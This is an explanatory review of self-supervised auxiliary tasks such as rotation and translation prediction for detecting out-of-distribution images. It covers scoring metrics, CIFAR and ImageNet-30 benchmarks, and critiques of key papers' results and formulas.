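# Rotation prediction and other self-supervised auxiliary tasks for anomaly detection

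## The detection task and how it is scored

An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, assigns every image to one of ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Given a photograph of a tulip, it still picks one of these classes, often with high confidence. Anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ from the training data, such as the tulip. Since 2018, one family of detectors has relied on auxiliary tasks that need no human labels. For instance, the network learns to tell whether a program has turned an image on its side, and how well it does this on a new image helps to show whether that image resembles the training data.

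Images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a source that the training data did not cover, usually an object class never trained on. The field is also called novelty detection, one-class classification and open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) finds that researchers use these names interchangeably despite real differences in set-up. Nearly all the methods compute an anomaly score for each image, meant to be higher for less normal images, and raise an alarm if the score is above some threshold.

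### What the detector trains on

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) tested one method in three settings. In the one-class setting, the network trains on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as ships, and the other nine classes serve as anomalies. The experimenter repeats this for each class and averages the ten results. In the unlabelled multi-class setting, the network trains on all ten classes without labels, and the anomalies come from elsewhere. The labelled multi-class setting adds the class names, so the detector can build on an ordinary classifier. In this setting the network usually has to classify accurately as well, since *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines OOD detection as a task that should not reduce the classifier's accuracy on the classes it knows.

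A result from one setting is weak evidence about another. With a single class, there is nothing to classify, and a network can satisfy its training objective by giving the same output for every input, normal or anomalous. Salehi and colleagues report this collapse in some one-class methods. An auxiliary task can supply the whole training signal in this setting. In the labelled setting, the network already has to learn to tell classes such as cats and trucks apart, and the auxiliary task can only add to that training. The amount of data also differs, with 5,000 images for one CIFAR-10 class and 50,000 for all ten. The meaning of "normal" changes too, since a dog is an anomaly for a detector trained only on ships but normal for one trained on all ten classes.

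### AUROC and FPR95

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal image. Suppose a detector gives three normal images the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three anomalies the scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an anomaly with a normal image. The anomalies at 0.7 and 0.9 each outscore all three normal images, which makes six pairs in the right order. The anomaly at 0.2 outscores only the normal image at 0.1, which makes a seventh. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 78%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The curve plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in the right order.

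AUROC needs no threshold, and either group can count as "positive". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every comparison unchanged. This is convenient because some methods, such as *CSI*, use high scores to mark images as normal rather than anomalous.

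FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, so it depends on which class counts as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as positives. In the example, catching 95% of three anomalies means catching all three, so the threshold drops to 0.2 and two of the three normal images raise false alarms, giving an FPR95 of 67%. Yang and colleagues, in their account of anomaly detection, treat normal images as positives. The threshold then has to accept all three normal images, and it also accepts one of the three anomalies, giving an FPR95 of 33% from the same scores. Lower is better under both conventions.

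Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare anomalies are. If each normal image appeared ten times, giving thirty normal images and three anomalies, both would stay the same. But precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, would fall from 3 in 5 to 3 in 23 at the threshold that catches every anomaly. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each anomaly in the ranking, would fall from 87% to 71%. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) declines to report AUROC for this reason. It argues that anomalies are rare in practice and that AUROC makes detectors look better than they are. Most papers still report AUROC.

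### Two reference points

The simplest detector for a classifier trained on labelled data is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Softmax, the last step in most classifiers, turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, one for each class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low value of the largest number as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They considered the probability itself unreliable, because softmax uses the exponential function, which magnifies small differences. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP still separated real digits from that noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to get even higher values and AUROC depends only on the ordering. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes. MSP needs no extra training or data, so it is the natural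 baseline in the labelled setting.

Outlier exposure gives the detector far more help. Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier and trained it further with a large set of real images from outside its classes. Write f(x) for the classifier's probabilities, y for the true class of a normal image x, and x′ for an outlier. The loss is

−log f_y(x) + λ · H(U; f(x′)),

where H is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability. The left-hand term keeps the classifier accurate on normal images, while the other, with λ = 0.5 for images, pushes its answer on outliers towards "any class equally". For CIFAR the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, minus the CIFAR images. Averaged over test sets kept out of training, the MSP score's AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and from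 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100. FPR95, with anomalies as positives, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% and from 62.7% to 38.5%. Real, varied images mattered: when the outliers were merely images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before.

How much outlier exposure helps depends on which anomalies appear in the test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a shared benchmark for about forty methods, uses training outliers that have no categories in common with the test outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised AUROC over MSP from 80.3% to 88.3% for anomalies that resembled the training outliers, but only from 77.8% to 81.4% for clearly different ones. Outlier exposure is therefore a strong baseline for self-supervised detectors, but the comparison is uneven because those detectors are usually trained without any outliers.

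### Where rotation prediction came from

A self-supervised task is one whose labels a program can make from the data. For example, the program can turn a photograph grey and train a network to predict the original colours, or cut out two patches and train it to predict their relative position. Researchers usually have little use for the predictions themselves. They train on such tasks in the hope that a network that solves them will have learned features useful for something else.

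Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) introduced a very simple self-supervised task in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. A program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network predicts which rotation was applied. The loss for an image is the average, over its four copies, of the negative log probability assigned to the correct rotation. They reasoned that a network cannot tell which way up a dog is without locating the dog, recognising its parts and learning how dogs usually stand in photographs. Quarter turns also leave no accidental clues, because a program can make them by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels. Resizing, by contrast, leaves faint traces that a network could use instead of the content. The task does not work for round objects, which look much the same at every angle.

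Rotation prediction was meant to learn features without labels, and on CIFAR-10 these features worked nearly as well as ones learned with labels. Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two blocks of a network on rotation alone, then used labels to train only the last block. This gave 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% when the whole network was trained with labels and 72.5% when the first two blocks kept random weights. Four rotations gave slightly better features than eight and clearly better ones than two, but the depth at which features were taken from the network mattered much more. In a network of four blocks, a classifier trained on the second block's output reached 89.1%, while one trained on the fourth block's output reached only 61.7%, which Gidaris and colleagues attributed to the later layers specialising in rotation.

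Anomaly detection can use a network's errors on rotation prediction as well as the features it learns from the task. A network trained only on ships has had no reason to learn which way up a tulip goes, so it may fail to predict a tulip's rotation. Contrastive learning, the other self-supervised approach relevant here, trains a network to produce similar representations for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar ones for different images.

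### The datasets, near and far

A few collections recur in almost every experiment.

| Dataset | Contents | Training / test images | Training images in a one-class run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 / 10,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes in 20 superclasses of 5, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2,500 (one superclass) |
| ImageNet-30 | 30 classes from the large ImageNet collection, cropped to 224×224 pixels | 39,000 / 3,000 | 1,300 |
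| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers, 32×32 pixels | 73,257 / 26,032 | Usually supplies the anomalies |

CIFAR-100 groups related classes into superclasses. For example, "flowers" covers orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips (*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). One-class experiments on CIFAR-100 usually treat a whole superclass as normal, so the normal data is more varied than in CIFAR-10, and there is half as much of it for training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues assembled ImageNet-30 as a harder test with larger pictures (*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 2019). They chose classes without obvious overlap, such as acorn, banjo, forklift and volcano, and avoided pairs like bee and honeycomb, where a picture of one may well contain the other.

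Anomalies that closely resemble the training data are called near-OOD, and those that plainly differ are called far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of ImageNet at low resolution) as near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because both show specific objects. They count SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. CIFAR-100 is especially close to CIFAR-10. The two share no classes, but CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 includes trucks, and both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this near/far grouping.

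The "near" and "far" labels are imprecise. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not judge by meaning which test sets were near to them, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Lower scores on the near group are therefore expected. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, MSP scores slightly worse on the far group (77.8%) than on the near one (80.3%). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distance with features from CLIP, a large pretrained model of images and text, and finds that SVHN is only moderately far from CIFAR-10.

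### Another dataset or another class

Anomalies taken from another dataset differ from the normal images in camera, cropping, compression and typical colours, as well as in subject. Yang and colleagues call a change in what an image depicts a semantic shift and a change in how it looks a covariate shift. Ahmed and Courville argue that a useful detector should flag semantic shifts and ignore the rest, since an object recogniser shouldn't raise an alarm over a new camera. What counts as semantic depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms but not for one that recognises beds.

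Ahmed and Courville backed the complaint with a deliberately crude detector that cannot recognize objects, a mixture of three Gaussian distributions fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10. Its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five standard tests against other datasets. It did badly only on cropped patches of LSUN, a collection of scenes, where it scored 58.1% and a simple measure of how many edges an image contains scored about 87.5%. They then ran the crude detector on a different test, in which one CIFAR-10 class at a time is left out of training and serves as the anomaly. Average precision fell to 11.2%, barely above the 10% that guessing would give.

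A detector can thus score highly on those dataset tests without recognising objects. Later benchmark builders accepted much of this. Zhang and colleagues dropped the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, on which the pixel model had scored above 99%, because the images contain obvious artefacts. They preferred pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which share a source and keep their scale, to the left-out-class test, which splits one dataset and so leaves fewer classes on both sides.

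Ahmed and Courville recommended the left-out-class test as the default, along with finer versions such as six kinds of spider with one kind held out, and used both to test rotation prediction in a labelled classifier. They advised against the one-class test on CIFAR-10 because the dataset was built for telling many objects apart, and that kind of one-class problem seldom comes up. Practical ones tend to involve subtle variations of a single object, which are much harder to detect than a frog among ships. They object to the test's relevance, but it does draw its normal images and anomalies from the same collection, which removes most of the shortcuts that come from differences between datasets. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data, averages only 58.8% AUROC on this test using raw pixels.

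## One-class experiments with transformation prediction

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, raised the average on the one-class CIFAR-10 test to 86.0%. They trained a network on a single class, without examples of anomalies, to recognise which of 72 geometric transformations an image had undergone. They then measured how well it recognised the transformations in a new image.

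Most earlier deep detectors relied on reconstruction. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Trained only on ships, it should rebuild a tulip badly, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. Golan and El-Yaniv dropped reconstruction. They reasoned that a network can only tell the transformed copies apart if it learns the geometry of the object, and that some of this geometry will be specific to the normal class. The task also penalises the collapse that troubles some one-class methods, because a network that gives the same output for every input would identify the right transformation only once in 72 tries.

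### Making the training set

The program either flips the image left to right or leaves it alone. It then shifts the image horizontally by a quarter of its width in either direction, or not at all, and does the same vertically with a quarter of its height. Finally, it rotates the result by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two flip options, nine shifts and four rotations give 2 × 9 × 4 = 72 combinations, one of which leaves the image unchanged.

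A shift leaves an empty strip along one or two edges, which the program fills with a reflection of the neighbouring pixels. In principle, a network could recognise the shift from this strip and ignore the object. Gidaris and colleagues had favoured quarter turns partly because these leave no such clues.

With CIFAR-10 ships as the normal class, the program turns 5,000 photographs into 360,000, each labelled by which transformation produced it. A Wide ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, then learns to predict these labels using cross-entropy loss. Training makes three passes through the enlarged set, about as many steps as 200 passes through the original 5,000 images.

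Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the balance of light and dark. Detection got worse, and they suspected that these transformations erase features that matter. They give no figures for these trials.

### The simple score

At test time the program makes all 72 copies of the new image, and the network outputs 72 probabilities for each copy. The detector then combines these 5,184 probabilities into a single score.

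Golan and El-Yaniv's simpler score is the average probability that the network gives to the correct transformation. Write T₁, …, T_k for the k transformations and yⱼ(Tᵢ(x)) for the probability that the network gives to transformation j when it sees image x altered by transformation i. The score is

(1/k) · Σᵢ yᵢ(Tᵢ(x)).

Unlike with an anomaly score, a higher value means a more normal image. The table shows an example with invented probabilities for a network trained on ships, using only four rotations.

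| Rotation applied | Probability given to that rotation: a new ship | Probability given to that rotation: a tulip |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 180° | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 270° | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Average (the score) | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Random guessing would score 0.25, so the tulip scores barely above chance. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.92 separates these two images. A truck on a road has an obvious upright position, so it might score much closer to the ship.

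### The Dirichlet score

For each copy, the simple score uses only the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Golan and El-Yaniv's main score also uses the probabilities of the wrong answers. It relies on the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one. The distribution has one parameter α for each entry, and together the parameters determine how large each entry tends to be and how much it varies.

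After training, Golan and El-Yaniv apply transformation i to every training image, collect the network's outputs and fit a Dirichlet distribution to them. They do this separately for each of the 72 transformations. A new image then gets the sum, over its 72 copies, of the log-likelihood of the network's output under the matching distribution. Dropping the terms that are the same for every image leaves

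n(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) · log yⱼ(Tᵢ(x)),

where αᵢⱼ is the fitted parameter for answer j to transformation i. Again, higher means more normal. If αᵢⱼ is above 1, a small probability for answer j lowers the score. If it is below 1, a small probability raises the score.

If the normal class looks much the same upside down, the network tends to split its probability for the unrotated copy between 0 and 180 degrees. In an invented example, the fitted Dirichlet parameters for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees might be 10, 0.5, 9 and 0.5. A typical normal image gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.025, 0.45 and 0.025, and an anomaly gives 0.5, 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025. The simple score is the same for both, because both put 0.5 on the correct answer. The Dirichlet score for this copy is about −8.9 for the normal image and −33.5 for the anomaly, because the network rarely confuses 0 with 90 degrees on normal images.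 *SORTAD* (2023), a later detector for tabular data, uses a Dirichlet score for the same reason.

When a transformation is easy to recognise, the parameters for the wrong answers fall below 1, and the score keeps rising as the probabilities of those answers approach zero. An anomaly can therefore outscore normal images if the network is even more certain about it than usual. *SORTAD* describes this problem and modifies the score to address it.

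Adding the 72 log-likelihoods also treats the copies as independent, although they all come from one image. Golan and El-Yaniv call this assumption naive and typically incorrect. They also fit the distributions to outputs on the same images that trained the network, and note that a separate set might work better. These issues may matter little in practice, because they describe the simple score's results as excellent and only slightly worse.

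### Results on four datasets

Golan and El-Yaniv tested the Dirichlet score on CIFAR-10, the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories), and cat and dog photographs rescaled to 64×64 pixels. They used the one-class setting for all four datasets, with five training runs for each class.

The baselines included one-class support vector machines on raw pixels and on an autoencoder's codes, and Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point and scores a new image by its distance from that point. The other three baselines were an energy-based network, an autoencoder combined with a mixture of Gaussians, and a detector built on an image generator. The table compares the new method with the baseline that had the highest mean on each dataset.

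| Dataset | Transformation prediction, mean AUROC | Best baseline, mean AUROC | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 64.8% | Deep SVDD |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 78.7% | 63.1% | Support vector machine on autoencoder codes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.5% | 92.8% | Support vector machine on raw pixels |
| Cats and dogs | 88.8% | 52.5% | Support vector machine on autoencoder codes |

The comparison favoured some of the baselines. Golan and El-Yaniv chose the settings of the support vector machines in hindsight to maximise test AUROC, but fixed the size of their own network before running any experiment. They ran the support vector machines and the generator-based detector only once because of the computing time, and took the Deep SVDD results from its original paper, which covered only CIFAR-10 among these datasets.

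The gap on CIFAR-10 is too wide for such details to explain. Even a detector that used the best baseline for each class, which nobody could choose without seeing the anomalies, would average only about 70%. The new method's standard error across runs was half a point or less for every class. The method beat every baseline on nine of the ten classes, and on aeroplanes it scored 74.7% against the best baseline's 74.9%. Its best classes were automobiles (95.7%) and horses (95.5%), and its worst was cats (72.4%).

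The lead was also large partly because the baselines did badly. On cats and dogs they were all close to chance, so the 36-point lead there shows that the method works where the others fail, but not how it would compare with a stronger method. On Fashion-MNIST, where each item sits on a plain background and the baselines already worked well, the lead shrank to less than a point. The new method did worse than the best baseline on coats, dresses, shirts and T-shirts, by as much as four points on dresses.

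A one-class CIFAR-10 test has 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalies, whereas anomalies are the minority in most practical situations. Golan and El-Yaniv therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. With normal images as the positives, the new method averaged 52.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.6% for the best baseline and 10% for guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, it averaged 67.3%, slightly below the 69.8% of the support vector machine on autoencoder codes, although the new method had a slightly higher AUROC.

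NIPS accepted *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018) and published its reviews. One referee objected that the experiments did not examine how accuracy depends on the variety of transformations, and another asked how much each transformation contributes and whether fewer would be enough. One of the two also suggested stronger comparisons, including a simple one-class detector on features from a standard image network such as VGG, and data closer to real applications, such as annotated surveillance video.

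### Where the method struggled

Scores on CIFAR-100 varied widely depending on which class was normal. The new method scored above 90% when the normal class was trees, people, or large man-made outdoor structures such as bridges. It scored 65.0% for insects, 59.1% for household electrical devices and 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects. For these invertebrates, a support vector machine on raw pixels did better, at 65.0%. With normal images as positives, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 6.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

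Golan and El-Yaniv blamed the variety within these classes. The electrical devices include clocks, keyboards, lamps, telephones and televisions, and the invertebrates include crabs, snails, spiders and worms. A network trained on such a mixture has to learn the usual position of several unrelated objects from 500 images of each. It will be less certain about new normal images and may also learn features general enough to work on anomalies.

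Orientation may matter as much as variety. Spiders and crabs are often photographed from above, at any angle, and a network cannot reliably predict the rotation of a picture that has no usual way up. Golan and El-Yaniv thought that the method works only if the network can recognise the transformations on normal images, and some small experiments with handwritten digits supported this. The effects of variety and orientation are hard to separate using the CIFAR-100 results alone, since a class such as invertebrates is varied and also includes many images with no usual way up.

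This weakness limits the method when the normal images form one broad category. The CIFAR-10 test hardly shows the weakness, because each class is a single kind of object.

### Separate heads for rotation and translation

In their 2019 paper on self-supervision, Hendrycks and colleagues adopted Golan and El-Yaniv's method and changed how the network outputs its prediction. Golan and El-Yaniv had worked without reference to rotation prediction as a way of learning features, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they were the first to connect the two.

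Hendrycks and colleagues began with rotation alone. The network learns the four-way task on one class, and the anomaly score is the negative sum of the probabilities it gives the correct rotation over the four copies of a test image, as in the ship and tulip example. This detector averaged 83.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, slightly above the 82.3% they list for Golan and El-Yaniv's detector. Golan and El-Yaniv themselves reported 86.0%, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the difference. The four rotations therefore match Golan and El-Yaniv's 72 transformations only if one accepts the lower figure.

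Their full method adds translations. The program rotates the image by one of the four angles and shifts it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels both vertically and horizontally, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible copies. The network no longer has to predict flips. The program only mirrors images at random during training, so the network learns to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image.

The network has three output layers, or heads. One predicts the rotation from four options, one the vertical shift from three, and one the horizontal shift from three. In Golan and El-Yaniv's network, "rotated by 90 degrees and shifted left" is one of 72 labels, so a prediction with the right rotation but the wrong shift counts as wrong. With separate heads, the rotation still counts as correct, and the network needs 10 outputs instead of one for each of the 36 combinations.

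For a copy G(x) with rotation r, vertical shift s and horizontal shift t, the score adds the three correct probabilities:

Σ_r Σ_s Σ_t [ p_rot(r | G(x)) + p_vert(s | G(x)) + p_horiz(t | G(x)) ].

An image scores 36 × 3 = 108 if the network makes every prediction correctly and with complete certainty. Assigning equal probability to every option gives 36 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 33. Hendrycks and colleagues call this sum an "anomaly score", but it is higher for normal images, so its sign must be reversed for a higher score to indicate an anomaly. *Fine-grained Anomaly Detection via Multi-task Self-Supervision* (2021) calls the detector MHRot, for multi-headed rotation, and other papers call it GT+.

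| Detector on one-class CIFAR-10 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deep InfoMax | 57.9% |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
| Invariant Information Clustering | 67.4% |
| Golan and El-Yaniv, as listed by Hendrycks and colleagues | 82.3% |
| Rotation alone | 83.3% |
| Outlier-exposure baseline | 87.3% |
| Rotation and translation, three heads | 90.1% |
| Three heads with outlier exposure | 95.6% |

Adding the translation tasks raised the score from 83.3% to 90.1%. This is the best-controlled comparison in the table because the two networks share the same backbone and training settings. Every class improved. Deer gained most, from 77.2% to 92.7%, while automobiles, already at 94.5%, rose only to 96.9%.

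The comparison with Golan and El-Yaniv is less clear because Hendrycks and colleagues also used a deeper network, a different training schedule and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They removed the flips as well. Any of these changes, as well as the separate heads, could explain their lead of eight points, or four using Golan and El-Yaniv's own figure.

Two methods in the lower rows of the ranking are also self-supervised. Deep InfoMax trains a network so that its features carry as much information as possible about the input, and Invariant Information Clustering groups images so that changes such as rotation do not affect the grouping. Deep InfoMax did no better than a support vector machine on raw pixels, so learning without labels is evidently not enough by itself. In this comparison, the tasks that required the network to detect rotations worked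 far better than the one that trained it to be insensitive to them, although the methods also differ in other ways.

Two referees of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues asked why rotation in particular should help with robustness and with unfamiliar inputs. One remained unconvinced after the reply and wanted to see whether tasks unrelated to rotation had the same effect. The one-class table shows that some other tasks do worse, but not why.

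### Larger images

Hendrycks and colleagues then ran the one-class test on ImageNet-30, where the score for rotation prediction alone fell to 65.3%. They made up most of the drop by adding tasks and changing the network.

| Detector on ImageNet-30 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Outlier-exposure baseline | 56.1% |
| Rotation alone | 65.3% |
| Rotation and translation | 77.9% |
| Rotation and self-attention | 81.6% |
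| Rotation, translation and self-attention | 84.8% |
| Rotation, translation, self-attention and resizing | 85.7% |

Hendrycks and colleagues added self-attention modules, which help the network compare distant parts of the image, and expected them to make an object's overall shape easier to learn. The modules added 16.3 points to rotation alone, more than the 12.6 points from translation. The two gains overlap, since translation added only 3.2 points to a network that already had self-attention. The last step, training the network to predict whether the program had resized the image, added 0.9 points.

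A large part of the improvement therefore came from the network's design, with the auxiliary task unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues report a similar effect from replacing the backbone, which in one case raised the result from 65.3% to 77.5%, a gain nearly as large as the one from translation. Two auxiliary tasks are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same network, and 65.3% is a poor estimate of what rotation prediction can do on larger images.

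### The claim to surpass full supervision

The self-supervised detectors scored higher than the outlier-exposure baseline on both datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues called this baseline "fully supervised" and concluded that a self-supervised model can outperform a fully supervised one.

The "supervised" baseline was a classifier trained to separate the one normal class from a large set of other images, but it never saw labelled examples from the classes used as anomalies in the test. For CIFAR-10, the other images were the ones used in the original outlier-exposure experiments. For ImageNet-30, they came from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories, excluding the thousand categories that include the test classes. Training used the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong.

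On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised detector beat the baseline on eight of the ten classes. The baseline was ahead by about two points on frogs and by ten on aeroplanes. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone on every class. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the same rotations and shifts to the outlier images and extended the usual outlier-exposure training to the transformation predictions, which raised the mean to 95.6%.

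The ImageNet-30 baseline looks suspiciously weak. It scored 56.1%, barely above chance, even though it learned from a very broad collection of real photographs and the same kind of classifier had reached 87.3% on CIFAR-10. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) later retested the baseline in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* and obtained 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet-30, well above the self-supervised detectors. The claim about supervision therefore does not hold on these two tests. The gain from adding translation to rotation and the large lead over earlier one-class methods do not depend on that baseline.

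## Adding rotation prediction to a labelled classifier

A labelled classifier can already detect anomalies using MSP, so rotation prediction has to improve on that baseline. In the same 2019 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues added the rotation task to a classifier trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which raised its mean AUROC against eight kinds of anomaly from 91.4% to 96.2%.

### One backbone, two heads

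The network has a single backbone, which turns an image into a list of features. A class head turns these features into ten class probabilities, and a rotation head turns them into four rotation probabilities. In training, the class head learns from the original image x and its label y, and the rotation head learns from the four rotated copies. The loss for one image is

−log p(y | x) − Σᵣ log p_rot(r | Rᵣ(x)),

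where Rᵣ(x) is the image rotated by r and the sum runs over 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Both parts of the loss adjust the backbone, so its features have to serve both tasks. The class head never has to recognise an upside-down ship as a ship.

In this formula, each of the four rotation terms has the same weight as the class term. In the paper's robustness experiments, each has an eighth of that weight, because the loss there averages the four terms and then halves the result. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they report no detection results with other weights.

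The detector uses both heads at test time. From the class head it takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution U and the class probabilities,

KL[U ‖ p] = Σ꜀ (1/10) · log((1/10) / p꜀).

The KL divergence is zero if the classifier gives every class 10%, and it grows as the classifier becomes more certain of one class. The detector also averages the rotation head's −log p_rot(r | Rᵣ(x)) over the four copies, and this average is large when the network gets the rotations wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the KL divergence to MSP because it combines well with the rotation term, and because the two had performed about equally well at detection in the earlier work on outlier exposure.

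### The sign of the combined score

As printed in the paper, the score is the KL divergence plus the average rotation loss. The KL divergence is high for confident predictions, and therefore for normal images, while the rotation loss is high for anomalies, so one of the two terms needs a minus sign.

Suppose the class head gives a new photograph of a ship 95.5% for "ship" and 0.5% for each other class, and gives a tulip 64% for "frog" and 4% for each other class. As in the earlier example, the rotation head gives the correct rotations probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 for the ship, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35 for the tulip.

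| | Ship | Tulip |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the class head | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Average rotation loss | 0.08 | 1.27 |
| Score as printed (sum) | 2.55 | 1.91 |
| Score with signs aligned (rotation loss minus KL divergence) | −2.39 | 0.63 |

The tulip should get the higher anomaly score, because both heads' outputs indicate that it is less familiar than the ship. The printed formula instead ranks the ship as more anomalous. With the signs aligned, both heads raise the tulip's score relative to the ship's.

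The error is probably only in the printed formula. The paper defines AUROC as the probability that an anomaly gets the higher score, and a detector whose two halves partly cancelled would be unlikely to beat MSP on all eight test sets. The README for Hendrycks and colleagues' code does not give the sign, and neither does the README for an independent version, *A Simplified Pytorch implementation of Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness*.

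### Results on eight test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of five runs. Three of the eight sets of anomalies are artificial. Gaussian images are noise drawn from a normal distribution, Rademacher images are made of values randomly set to −1 or 1, and Blobs images are computer-generated shapes with distinct edges. The other five sets are photographs of textures, house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365 and LSUN), and the objects in CIFAR-100. FPR95 treats anomalies as positives.

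| Anomalies | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Rademacher noise | 97.5% | 99.1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Blobs | 94.6% | 98.9% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| SVHN | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Places365 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| LSUN | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
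| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The gain varies widely across datasets. Textures and SVHN account for almost three fifths of the fall in mean FPR95. On CIFAR-100, the dataset closest to the training data, FPR95 fell by one point. The paper reports no spread across the five runs, so that fall could be due to chance.

AUROC on CIFAR-100 still rose by 3.7 points. FPR95 may not reflect such a gain because it depends on where the hardest anomalies fall in the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when anomalies rank at the very top, also rose, from 54.1% to 67.7%. The method therefore got better at detecting the more obvious CIFAR-100 anomalies, but catching 95% of all the anomalies would still mean a false alarm on almost half of the normal images.

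According to the paper's abstract, self-supervision greatly improves detection of difficult anomalies close to the training data. The one-class results support this claim better than the results here do, because only the two noise sets gained less AUROC than CIFAR-100, and MSP already scored above 96% on those two.

The comparison also cannot show where the gain comes from, because the baseline network had no rotation training and its score did not use rotations. The baseline score also used MSP instead of the KL divergence, though that probably matters little. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report results for the two-headed network scored by its class head alone, which would have shown what the training contributes, or by its rotation head alone, which would have shown how well the rotation errors detect anomalies.

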